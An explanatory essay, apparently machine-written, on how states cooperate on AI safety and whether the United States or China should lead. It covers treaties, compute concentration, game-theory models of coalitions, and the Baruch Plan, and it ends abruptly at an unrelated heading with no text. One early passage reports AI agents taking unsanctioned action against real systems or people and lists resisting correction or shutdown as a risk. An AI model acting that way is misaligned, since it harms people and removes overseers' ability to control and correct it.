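# International cooperation on AI safety and which states should lead it

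## What states negotiate over, and what it means to lead

International cooperation on AI safety is governments' joint effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes treaties, summit declarations, joint testing of AI systems and a growing number of committees and organisations. Developers in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable systems, so an agreement that lacked either country would leave much of the danger in place. Governments and scholars disagree about whether these two countries should run the cooperation as well as join it. Opponents argue that each wants to stay ahead, and that a state in a race is poorly suited to protecting everyone else's safety.

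### The technology, the danger and the states involved

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The definition moves with the technology, which is awkward for lawmakers, and they have drawn their lines in different places. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known approaches. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose model by its breadth, as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 instead sets a threshold for computation, covering models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

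A single compute threshold is practical for a statute, but compute tracks capability only loosely. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, speculatively estimates that OpenAI's August 2025 flagship, GPT-5, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, which would put it below California's threshold. Grok 4, a model from the American company xAI with a slightly lower capability score, comes out well above the threshold at 5 × 10^26.

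AI safety is the prevention of serious harm from AI systems, whether people misuse them or the systems behave in ways their makers did not intend. Schwab and colleagues list among the risks help with developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capability, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. The last of these is no longer hypothetical. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

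AI safety is a narrower subject than AI governance, which also covers bias, privacy, jobs and energy use. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) observe in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that many low- and middle-income countries see governance as part of a larger effort to use AI for development. Governments may therefore want different things from talks on AI, so it matters a good deal who sets the agenda.

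A major power, here, is a state without which a frontier AI agreement would fail, currently the United States or China. A middle power has wealth, expertise or a key supply but no leading frontier developer, though scholars disagree about the term. Some define it by military and material strength, others by regional influence or by how a state describes itself. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, reserves it for the most advanced economies outside the two major powers. Schwab and colleagues instead include states without a frontier developer that can still influence AI through their market, regional influence or rules. Kenya and Nigeria qualify under this definition, and are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers in the sample. France and Canada are borderline because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though their estimated computation is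 below California's threshold. A coalition of middle powers would therefore be a club of rich countries under Leicht's definition but not under that of Schwab and colleagues.

Many other states neither build frontier AI nor have much say in the rules for it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a cycle in which countries with the chips and the researchers also shape the standards, which then favour them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar complaint in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

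### How concentrated frontier AI is

Most AI compute, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI, is in the United States. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. An earlier Epoch AI count, for May 2025, put about three-quarters in the United States and 15% in China. That count measured a different quantity, the performance of computing clusters, so the two Chinese figures do not show a decline.

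Smuggling makes any estimate of China's computing capacity rough. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 "H100-equivalents" (the capacity of that many Nvidia H100 chips) were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all Chinese compute, which implies a Chinese total near two million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. China's share would then be about 12%, close enough to Epoch's 10% to suggest that the order of magnitude is right.

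The imbalance also shows at single sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Washington would be negotiating over machines that private companies own. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, up from 63% in early 2024. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, which gives Taiwan leverage over the whole supply even though it has no frontier developer.

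Measured by what the models can do, the distance between the two countries is much shorter. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). These were among the leading models in its data for spring 2026:

| Developer | Country | Model and release | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 156.6 |
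| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 156.2 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 155.1 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview), April 2026 | 150.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 149.9 |

The top American model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scores about eight points higher on this measure than the top Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, which is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two models' margins of error overlap. Few other countries compete at this level. The commentator Dror Poleg, who charted Epoch's model database in August 2026, found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation spent on training frontier models.

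Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, which means that Moonshot publishes its trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run it. In a May 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The true lag may be longer, because public tests understate it by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis that compares them with private tests, which developers cannot tune their models to. Even eight months is a short time in diplomacy, since the European Union took twenty months to ratify its first AI treaty after signing it.

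### Treaties, declarations and technical cooperation

JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI as the first legally binding treaty of its kind. A treaty binds a state once the state has ratified it and the treaty has entered into force. To ratify a treaty, a state approves it under its own procedures and formally notifies the other parties. Signing is an earlier and weaker step. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, shows that the EU signed in September 2024 and ratified in May 2026. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, but the database listed no ratification for either in mid-2026.

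A binding treaty can also be loosely worded. Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, each party "shall apply this Convention" to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, a party need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and it declares for itself how it will do so. The firmer duty therefore largely excludes the private companies that build most frontier AI.

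A political declaration creates no legal duty. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, governments agreed that general-purpose AI might do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but their declaration did not oblige any of them to act. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, classes such texts as soft law, along with the principles of the OECD (the organisation of mostly rich market economies) and the UN's Global Digital Compact. But states can agree on a declaration quickly, even with rivals they would never join in a treaty.

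Technical cooperation requires even less of states. Officials and scientists compare ways of testing models, share results and work on common standards, but their governments promise nothing about their own conduct. Its weakness is that, as Schwab and colleagues found across twenty jurisdictions, almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on its findings.

Legal force alone is a poor basis for ranking these forms. Only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI, so it is unclear how far they apply to frontier models. Some practitioners also expect voluntary practices, such as shared testing and common standards, to become market expectations that companies cannot easily ignore.

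### Four meanings of leadership

American or Chinese "leadership" on AI safety could mean setting the agenda, having extra decision-making power, hosting or funding an institution, or accepting limits before other states do. A state can take on one of these roles without the others.

Setting the agenda means deciding what other states discuss. Britain did this in 2023 when it convened the Bletchley summit on the dangers of advanced AI, which led to a group of national safety institutes and an international scientific report. It did so even though it had no way to stop a frontier developer abroad and its best-known laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Companies shape the agenda too. Okolo and Raji argue that firms such as Google, OpenAI and Baidu set de facto standards that other countries follow. Natorski maintains that states still decide what goes on the agenda and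 what they commit to. Both claims can be true, because Natorski is describing the texts that governments negotiate, while Okolo and Raji are describing the technology that reaches countries whatever those texts contain.

Extra decision power can be formal, such as a veto or a larger share of the votes under an organisation's charter. In AI, the clearest case so far is informal. Kerry and colleagues judge that no broader consensus on limiting military AI is possible until Washington and Beijing agree, which gives each a veto in practice. A state with such a veto can block an agreement without having proposed anything, but it cannot necessarily get the agreement it wants.

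Hosting an institution gives a state slower influence, through staff, budgets and meeting schedules. China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based it in Shanghai and became the first of its 38 founding members to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). But a host cannot make other states join, and The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* noted that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29 signatories. In November, China's ambassador in Washington was still urging the United States to join, UA.News reported in *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

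A state can also lead by accepting limits first and hoping that others follow, as the EU has done. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, the EU is the only one that imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Most of the frontier developers under that duty are foreign, so the EU gives up less than it appears to. The United States or China would give up much more by moving first.

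Schwab and colleagues summarise a dispute over whether anyone follows the EU. One side argues that European rules need not spread, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for European customers. The other side replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that companies that sign the code would end up applying it worldwide because building a separate model for each market costs too much. The answer seems to depend on how much a given rule changes the model rather than only the documents. Leicht is also sceptical, because the EU has repeatedly delayed putting its AI Act into effect and enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile.

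### The forums in late 2026

Governments discuss AI safety in many forums. The newest is the dialogue between the United States and China, announced on 26 September 2026 according to The Business Times. None of the forums below yet subjects both countries to binding rules on frontier AI. China took no part in negotiating the Council of Europe's convention, and the United States is not a member of WAICO.

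| Forum | Members | Binding? | Convener |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series, since 2023 | Governments that accept the host's invitation | No, declarations | The host government, such as Britain in 2023 and France in 2025 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | The G7 countries | No, voluntary code of conduct | The G7 |
| OECD AI principles | OECD members and other adherents | No, recommendation | The OECD |
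| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government AI safety and security institutes | No, technical cooperation | The participating governments |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | European and other states, and the EU | Yes, for parties that ratify | The Council of Europe |
| REAIM summits on military AI | Participating governments | No, calls for action | The host government |
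| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Experts on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | No | The United Nations |
| WAICO | 38 founding members by November 2026 | Yes, as to the founding agreement | China, as proposer and host |
| US–China AI dialogue | The United States and China | No, talks | The two governments |

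## Why an agreement needs the states that build the most advanced AI

No forum yet binds both the United States and China. How much this matters depends on what an agreement is for. A safety research programme could survive without one of the two countries, but a ban on dangerous training probably could not.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can be shut out. Protection from an uncontrolled AI system would be a public good for the whole world. Every state would benefit, including those that did nothing to provide it, so each has a reason to free ride by leaving the effort to others. Inside a country, the government can overcome free riding by taxing people and passing laws, but no institution has that power over states.

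### Total effort, best effort and weakest link

In his book *Why cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by how states' contributions combine. Some depend on total effort, such as cuts in carbon dioxide emissions, because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. Others depend on the best single effort, so one successful state can supply everyone. The remaining type depends on the weakest link. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* gives the classic example of an island whose inhabitants each build a stretch of dyke, where the whole island's protection depends on the lowest stretch.

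Polio involves both of the last two types. As Barrett recounts in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), an American charity paid for the research behind both polio vaccines, which the whole world now uses. No treaty was necessary, because the benefit to the United States alone exceeded the cost. Eradicating the disease is much harder, because every country remains at risk if the virus survives in any one of them.

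As with a vaccine, one group can do safety research that benefits others. If one laboratory publishes a reliable way to detect that a model is hiding a dangerous ability, every developer can use it. A rich state might fund that work purely for its own benefit. If the cost is too high for one state, several can share it, as European governments did for the physics laboratory CERN. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint "Safety Project" with its own compute, engineers and access to models, because governments and companies may otherwise spend too little on safety research. Such a project would not need every major power, but it would need access to frontier models, and therefore the help of American or Chinese companies.

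Safety research reduces risk only if developers use the results. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Better research in one country does little to prevent harm from a careless developer in another, so developers in every country need to apply the results.

Limits on dangerous training are harder to classify, because the answer depends on the danger. If more frontier development simply means more accidents and misuse, each state's restraint removes some of the risk, and safety depends on their combined effort. If a single uncontrollable system could endanger everyone, safety depends on the least careful developer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take the second view in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They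 work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, without enforcement elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. If these estimates are right, an agreement needs both countries, but they are not enough on their own.

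Incident response also resembles a weakest-link problem, but a milder one. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) uses the term "weaker-link" for goods such as disease control and the control of computer viruses. Every state's effort helps, but the poorest effort does disproportionate harm. When the respiratory disease SARS broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret, and within weeks it had spread around the world. Barrett notes that China had broken no reporting rule, because the international health regulations then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. A serious AI incident would most likely begin at a frontier developer, so a warning system without the United States or China would miss many warnings. Containing the incident could involve many more countries, since a stolen model can run in any suitable data centre.

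### Ten equal states

Limiting training is the most demanding of these tasks because a state has to give something up. Barrett's best-known model, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), concerns agreements that require this kind of sacrifice. It starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between sovereign states, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving.

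*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) sets out the three stages of the usual version of the model. States first decide separately whether to join. The members then choose the action that is best for them as a group. Finally, each outsider does what is best for itself.

Suppose, as an illustration, that ten equal states could each hold back from dangerous training. A state that holds back loses 3.5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. If *k* states hold back, each of them ends up with *k* − 3.5, and each of the others gets the full *k*.

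| States that restrain | Result for each member | Result for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | (none) |

No state shows restraint alone, because it would give up 3.5 to get 1 back. States in groups of two or three also lose. The smallest group whose members gain has four states, and each gains only 0.5.

That small gain is enough to keep all four states in the group. If one left, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing to restrain themselves, so they would stop. The state that left would then get 0 instead of the 0.5 it gets by staying.

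A fifth state, by contrast, expects the four to restrain themselves whether or not it joins, so it would get 4 by staying out and 1.5 by joining. It stays out, and so does every state after it. The agreement is therefore stable at four members, even though all ten states would be better off if they all restrained themselves. Full cooperation would be worth 65 in total, while the four-member agreement is worth 26, of which 24 goes to the six states outside it.

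More generally, if restraint costs *c* and gives *b* to every state, the stable size is the smallest whole number above *c*/*b*. The number of states in the world doesn't affect this size, as long as there are enough to form the group. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) used a cost of 5 and a benefit of 2, which gives a stable size of three whether there are three states or two hundred.

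Making restraint more valuable can shrink the stable agreement. Suppose each state's restraint gives 2 to everyone, twice as much as before, while the cost stays at 3.5. Two states are then enough to gain from cooperating, so the stable size falls from four to two, and the agreement delivers 20% of what full cooperation would, down from 40%. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett similarly finds that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when there is most to gain from it. Even if AI risk is as serious as some researchers believe, that alone won't bring states into an agreement.

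The exact numbers deserve little weight because, as Karp and Simon (2012) point out in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, the consensus about small coalitions grew out of particular worked examples. Other assumptions can give more favourable results. Geoffrey Heal's *Formation of International Environmental Agreements* (1994) shows that free riding need not threaten a larger coalition if cutting pollution involves fixed costs or if one member's efforts reinforce another's. The same could apply to AI if, for example, a system for inspecting data centres were expensive to develop but much cheaper to extend to another member. The more durable part of Barrett's argument is that negotiators should ask what happens to the agreement if one more state leaves.

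### Two states with most of the risk

An agreement on frontier AI needs the United States and China because other states have very little dangerous training to give up. If ten states were equal and any four were enough for an agreement to work, no particular state would be indispensable.

Suppose instead that two of the ten states create most of the risk. If either one restrains itself, every state gains 4, but the state that restrains itself also loses 6. The other eight have nothing significant to restrain.

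| Which of the two restrain | Result for each of the two | Result for each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only one | −2 for the one that restrains, 4 for the other | 4 |
| Both | 2 | 8 |

A state that restrains alone loses 2. If both restrain, each receives 8, gives up 6 and gains 2. If one left, the other would be losing 2 and would stop too, so the state that left could not keep collecting 4 from the other's restraint. Each state is therefore choosing between gaining 2 by staying and ending up with 0 by leaving, so both stay.

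Both states are pivotal, meaning that the agreement fails if either refuses, whatever the other eight do. In climate policy, VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* argues for negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters, because UN talks include even states with tiny emissions. The equivalent list for frontier AI would be much shorter.

The example treats the two states as equals, although the United States has far more computing power. But if Scher and colleagues are roughly right about how soon a Chinese company could catch up, an agreement still needs China, because if the United States paused alone, it would soon lose its lead without removing the danger.

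The benefits are very uneven. The agreement is worth 68 in total, of which the two pivotal states receive 2 each and the other eight receive 8 each, although the two pivotal states bear the whole cost. This gives the two considerable bargaining power, because the others would still come out ahead if they gave up a good part of their 8 to secure the agreement. If each of the eight gave 2 to the pivotal states, for instance, they would keep 6 each and the pivotal states would end up with 10 each.

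Economists call such transfers side payments, and states have used them before. In 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer, created a fund through which rich countries covered the extra costs of poorer ones. In AI, much of the world would instead be paying its two largest economies, which would be hard to defend in most parliaments. A pivotal state might therefore ask for something other than money, such as extra votes, a lighter inspection regime or a say over who else may build frontier models.

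A pivotal state's power to insist on these things is limited, even in the model. If it refuses to join, it loses its own gain of 2, so the others may doubt that it would walk away. The other pivotal state can hold out just as easily, and if both demand too much, all ten states get nothing.

### Where the model is too simple

Everyone in these examples knows exactly how much safety a given act of restraint will add. Nobody knows this about AI, and the uncertainty could damage an agreement more than one might expect. Barrett (2013) examines what happens when crossing a threshold leads to catastrophe.

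Barrett begins with an experiment by Milinski and colleagues. Six players received €40 each and could pay into a common pot over ten rounds. If the pot reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, each player had a 90% chance of losing everything. The players could not communicate, and only five of the ten groups reached the target. Barrett calculates that a treaty would have fixed this. Under the treaty, each player would pay in €20 and keep €20. If one player dropped out, the other five would do best to pay in €84 between them, leaving the dropout to cover the missing €36 and finish with €4, so nobody would gain by leaving.

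A known threshold can make a hard problem fairly easy, because every state can see that one more defection means disaster, and the treaty only has to settle who contributes what. When Barrett makes the location of the threshold uncertain, coordination normally collapses. Contributing slightly less then raises the chance of catastrophe only slightly, so states are again tempted to free ride. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be matters much less.

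AI looks like the difficult case. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals for treaties that would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations, but they acknowledge that nobody knows what scale is dangerous. Governments could still agree on a threshold. They would then know when someone had broken the rules, but not whether the breach had brought catastrophe closer. In Barrett's model, states stay in an agreement because they know whether a breach would bring catastrophe closer.

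The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker with stable preferences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives an American counterexample. A 2023 presidential order required companies building powerful models to share safety information with the government, but the requirement disappeared after a change of administration. A foreign government deciding whether to restrain its own developers would have to consider what the next president might do. Even an agreement that benefits the United States as a whole could fail if political leaders in Washington stopped supporting it.

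The private companies that own most of the compute complicate an agreement further, because their costs and benefits differ from a state's. A company that stops a training run bears much of the cost but receives a tiny part of the worldwide benefit, and its shareholders may press it to go faster. A government that promises restraint is promising to make these companies comply. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also raises the possibility that a government might sign an agreement and secretly continue development through classified programmes or private firms. Much of the cost of 6 may come from the fear of falling behind a rival, which is the subject of models of an AI race.

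The model may be too pessimistic because it describes a single decision, whereas governments deal with each other for decades and can punish a broken promise later. Game theorists have shown that sufficiently patient players who expect to keep meeting can sustain almost any cooperative arrangement. Barrett objects in his 1999 article that states can renegotiate. Punishing a violator usually hurts the states that do the punishing, so they are tempted to forgive it and start again. Full cooperation may then be impossible to sustain among three or more players, but two can sustain it because each can stop restraining itself when the other does. This is encouraging for an agreement centered on the United States and China, at least if each can tell what the other is doing.

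Repeated dealings may also help larger groups. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) models a coalition whose members cooperate only partially, and finds that it can be large and grow over time. Researchers have not settled how far any of this applies to AI. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a literature review, found broad agreement that competition undermines safety precautions. The main disagreement was over whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

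Dangerous activity can also move to states outside the agreement, which economists call leakage. When some countries restrict pollution, their industries' costs rise and production shifts to countries without the restriction. AI developers might likewise train their models in non-member states, or chips that members no longer use for training might end up in data centres there.

Modest leakage would undo the two-state agreement. Suppose that a quarter of the risk each pivotal state removes reappears elsewhere. Each one's restraint is then worth 3 to every state instead of 4. If both take part, each gains 6 and gives up 6, so neither has a reason to join. The other eight states would still gain 6 each, so they might have to pay the pivotal states to maintain the agreement.

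Leakage is probably slow at the frontier for now, because the largest training runs need enormous data centres and almost all the chips they use come from one manufacturer. Leakage will get easier as better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability. The usual remedy is to widen the membership. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* describes how the effort to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, a group of ozone-damaging chemicals, began with 24 countries in 1987 under the Montreal Protocol. Every UN member eventually ratified the protocol, and the worldwide phase-out was complete by 2010. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which an AI agreement might not be able to do.

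The case for including both the United States and China in an agreement is therefore strongest for limits on frontier training and much weaker for joint research. It is an argument only for including them, not for letting them lead. After the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the treaty could not enter into force without Russia's ratification. Russia's power to block the treaty was not a good reason to put it in charge of climate policy.

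## Whether a state that must take part should also lead

The case for American or Chinese leadership usually starts from the point that little will work without those two countries. To get from there to the conclusion that one of them should be in charge takes two more premises:

1. An agreement to limit dangerous AI will fail unless a certain state takes part.
2. That state will take part only if it leads.
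3. The agreement it would lead is better than anything other states could achieve without it.
4. Therefore, that state should lead.

The premise that some states must take part is fairly secure for limits on frontier training and weaker for joint research. The premise that those states should also lead is too strong as it stands. The United States and China both belong to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, and neither runs it.

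A more believable version of the argument is that a major power will join only on terms it helped to write. That is true of most states, since no government can bind another without its consent. But it only justifies including that power in the drafting, which every party to a negotiation expects anyway. If being indispensable entitled a state to lead, the two pivotal states, the United States and China, would have equal claims to lead.

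The third premise depends on what the state demands in return for joining. Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?* describes the case of the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France proposed in 2017 and launched with other governments in 2020. The first Trump administration demanded a clause in its founding terms that confined it to applying AI rather than "developing high-level AI norms or policy". The original understanding was only that the partnership could not make binding policy, but for at least three years its steering committee treated AI governance as off limits for the partnership's experts. Outside observers had thought governance was the partnership's main purpose.

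Bryson was one of those experts, so this is partly a frustrated insider's account. The steering committee also seems to share the blame with Washington. Even so, American membership required a clause that made the body much less useful.

Critics of leadership by major powers generalise from cases like this to argue that a regulated party should not write its own rules. The best reply is that regulated parties write all treaties, because there is no world legislature to do it, and that rules drafted without their engineers are often unworkable. This reply is convincing when the states that write a treaty are also the ones it protects, but less so for frontier AI, where two states might write the rules and nearly two hundred would live with whatever risk remained.

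### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put them under international control. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect other nuclear activities. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Baruch reasoned that this would make verification fairly simple, because a government would be breaking the rules just by having a uranium enrichment plant.

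Baruch took much of this from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which American officials and scientists had finished three months earlier. He added automatic punishment for violators, which the five permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to block. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

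Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a counterproposal. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares the two plans, which differed most over what should happen first.

| Question | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first? | A working system of control, starting with a survey of raw materials | A ban on atomic weapons |
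| When do the American bombs go? | After control is working | Within three months |
| Who runs dangerous plants? | The international authority | No international owner; UN committees oversee the agreement |
| Does the veto apply? | Not to punishment for violations | To all atomic matters |
| Who punishes violators? | The parties jointly, at once | Each state, under its own laws |

The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed an order of steps that would leave it better off if the process broke down partway. If Baruch's plan had broken down after the survey, the United States would still have had its bombs and would have learned where the Soviet Union's uranium was. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have abandoned the process early and lost little. If Gromyko's plan had broken down after three months, the United States would have destroyed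 its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were building.

Most of the other members sided with Washington. A cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), records that Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico all spoke in support of the American approach on the day Gromyko presented his plan. In October, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the American plan as a way to keep the US monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. A Soviet scientific adviser warned Molotov that their country appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

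At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The ten votes achieved nothing because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of atomic and hydrogen bombs in the world grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

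Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had more than enough reasons to fail besides being written by the leading nuclear power. The American and Soviet governments mistrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and four decades later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up whatever the Americans offered. One study does come close to blaming the plan's American authorship. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have taken from nuclear history, the study concluded that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

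The Baruch Plan shows that a draft written by the leading state can win over nearly everyone except the one state whose agreement is needed, and that the order of concessions can matter as much as their content. It can't show that a neutral author would have succeeded.

### Knowledge and cost

Another argument for having the major powers lead is that they have the most expertise in AI. Someone has to decide which AI systems are dangerous and what inspectors should look for, and the people best able to do so mostly work in the United States and China.

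But most of them work for companies. Zaidi and Dafoe list this among the main differences from the 1940s, when states controlled and funded nuclear technology. If a government leads because of what its companies know, it first has to get that knowledge from them, and it may know little more than a foreign government with a good testing institute.

Knowledge can also pass from states to an international body. Baruch wanted his proposed atomic authority to do its own research and become "the world's leader in the field of atomic knowledge", because it could not otherwise recognise misuse. An international AI body could likewise hire its own experts and test models itself, if developers gave it access. But under Baruch's plan, the United States would share only enough for other governments to understand the proposal until they ratified the treaty. They would therefore have committed themselves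 while knowing less than the state that had drafted the terms.

Supporters also argue that major powers should lead because they would have to give up the most. It seems unfair to let countries with no AI development to stop decide how much restraint is enough, and a majority that gives up nothing might demand too much.

The usual reply is that these states would be paying to remove a danger they created. A factory that has to clean up a river it polluted bears the whole cost, but few people think it should set the pollution limit. The analogy is imperfect because a government can force the factory to comply, whereas nobody can force the United States or China. Their costs therefore give them bargaining power, and perhaps a fair claim to help with those costs. But a right to compensation does not by itself entitle a state to decide what other states may build.

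### Order from one strong state

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger made the classic argument for a single leader in *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973). He thought the Great Depression was so deep and long because no country stabilised the world economy. Britain had done so before the First World War but was no longer able to, and the United States was unwilling to take over. A stabiliser keeps its markets open to struggling countries' goods, continues lending abroad in bad times and supplies money during financial panics. Every country is tempted to leave this work to others, but a large enough economy may take it on anyway because its own share of the benefit exceeds the cost.

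Political scientists developed this idea into hegemonic stability theory, in which a hegemon is a state strong enough to set rules for other states and keep those rules working. The theory fits some parts of AI safety well. For example, the United States could pay for safety research or a shared testing centre by itself and still gain more than it spent.

It applies poorly to limits on training. In the earlier example of two states that create most of the risk, a state that restrains itself alone loses 2, and being the stronger of the two does not make it willing to do so. The United States also could not make the world safe just by holding back, because Chinese developers are so close behind.

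Duncan Snidal considered this kind of case in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) and argued that a small group of states can supply what a hegemon supplies if each gains from the group's success and can see that the effort would collapse without its participation. In the two-state example, each gains 2 if both hold back. Snidal also questioned whether a hegemon's order is good for everyone. A state strong enough to provide a public good is often strong enough to make others pay for it, and may keep most of the benefit.

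Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), accepted that American power had helped to create the post-war economic institutions but denied that they needed American dominance to survive. Institutions give governments information about each other and make new agreements easier to reach, and maintaining an institution is easier than building another. If Keohane is right, a strong state may help to found an institution without having to run it permanently.

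The control of nuclear technology after the Baruch Plan seems to support this. Backovsky and Bryson credit American leadership with much of its success, from President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace initiative in 1953 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They think that success also depended on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors were independent enough to contradict Washington. In 2003, the agency's director told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Backovsky and Bryson want the United States to lead on AI in the same way, without monopolising the institutions.

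In the nuclear case, the Non-Proliferation Treaty stopped most countries from getting nuclear weapons but let five, including the United States, keep theirs. American leadership worked mainly by restraining others. A frontier AI agreement, by contrast, would ask major powers to restrict their own development. According to *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, there is no clear example of major powers doing this for a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute, which is close to what an AI agreement would require.

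### The Medicare files

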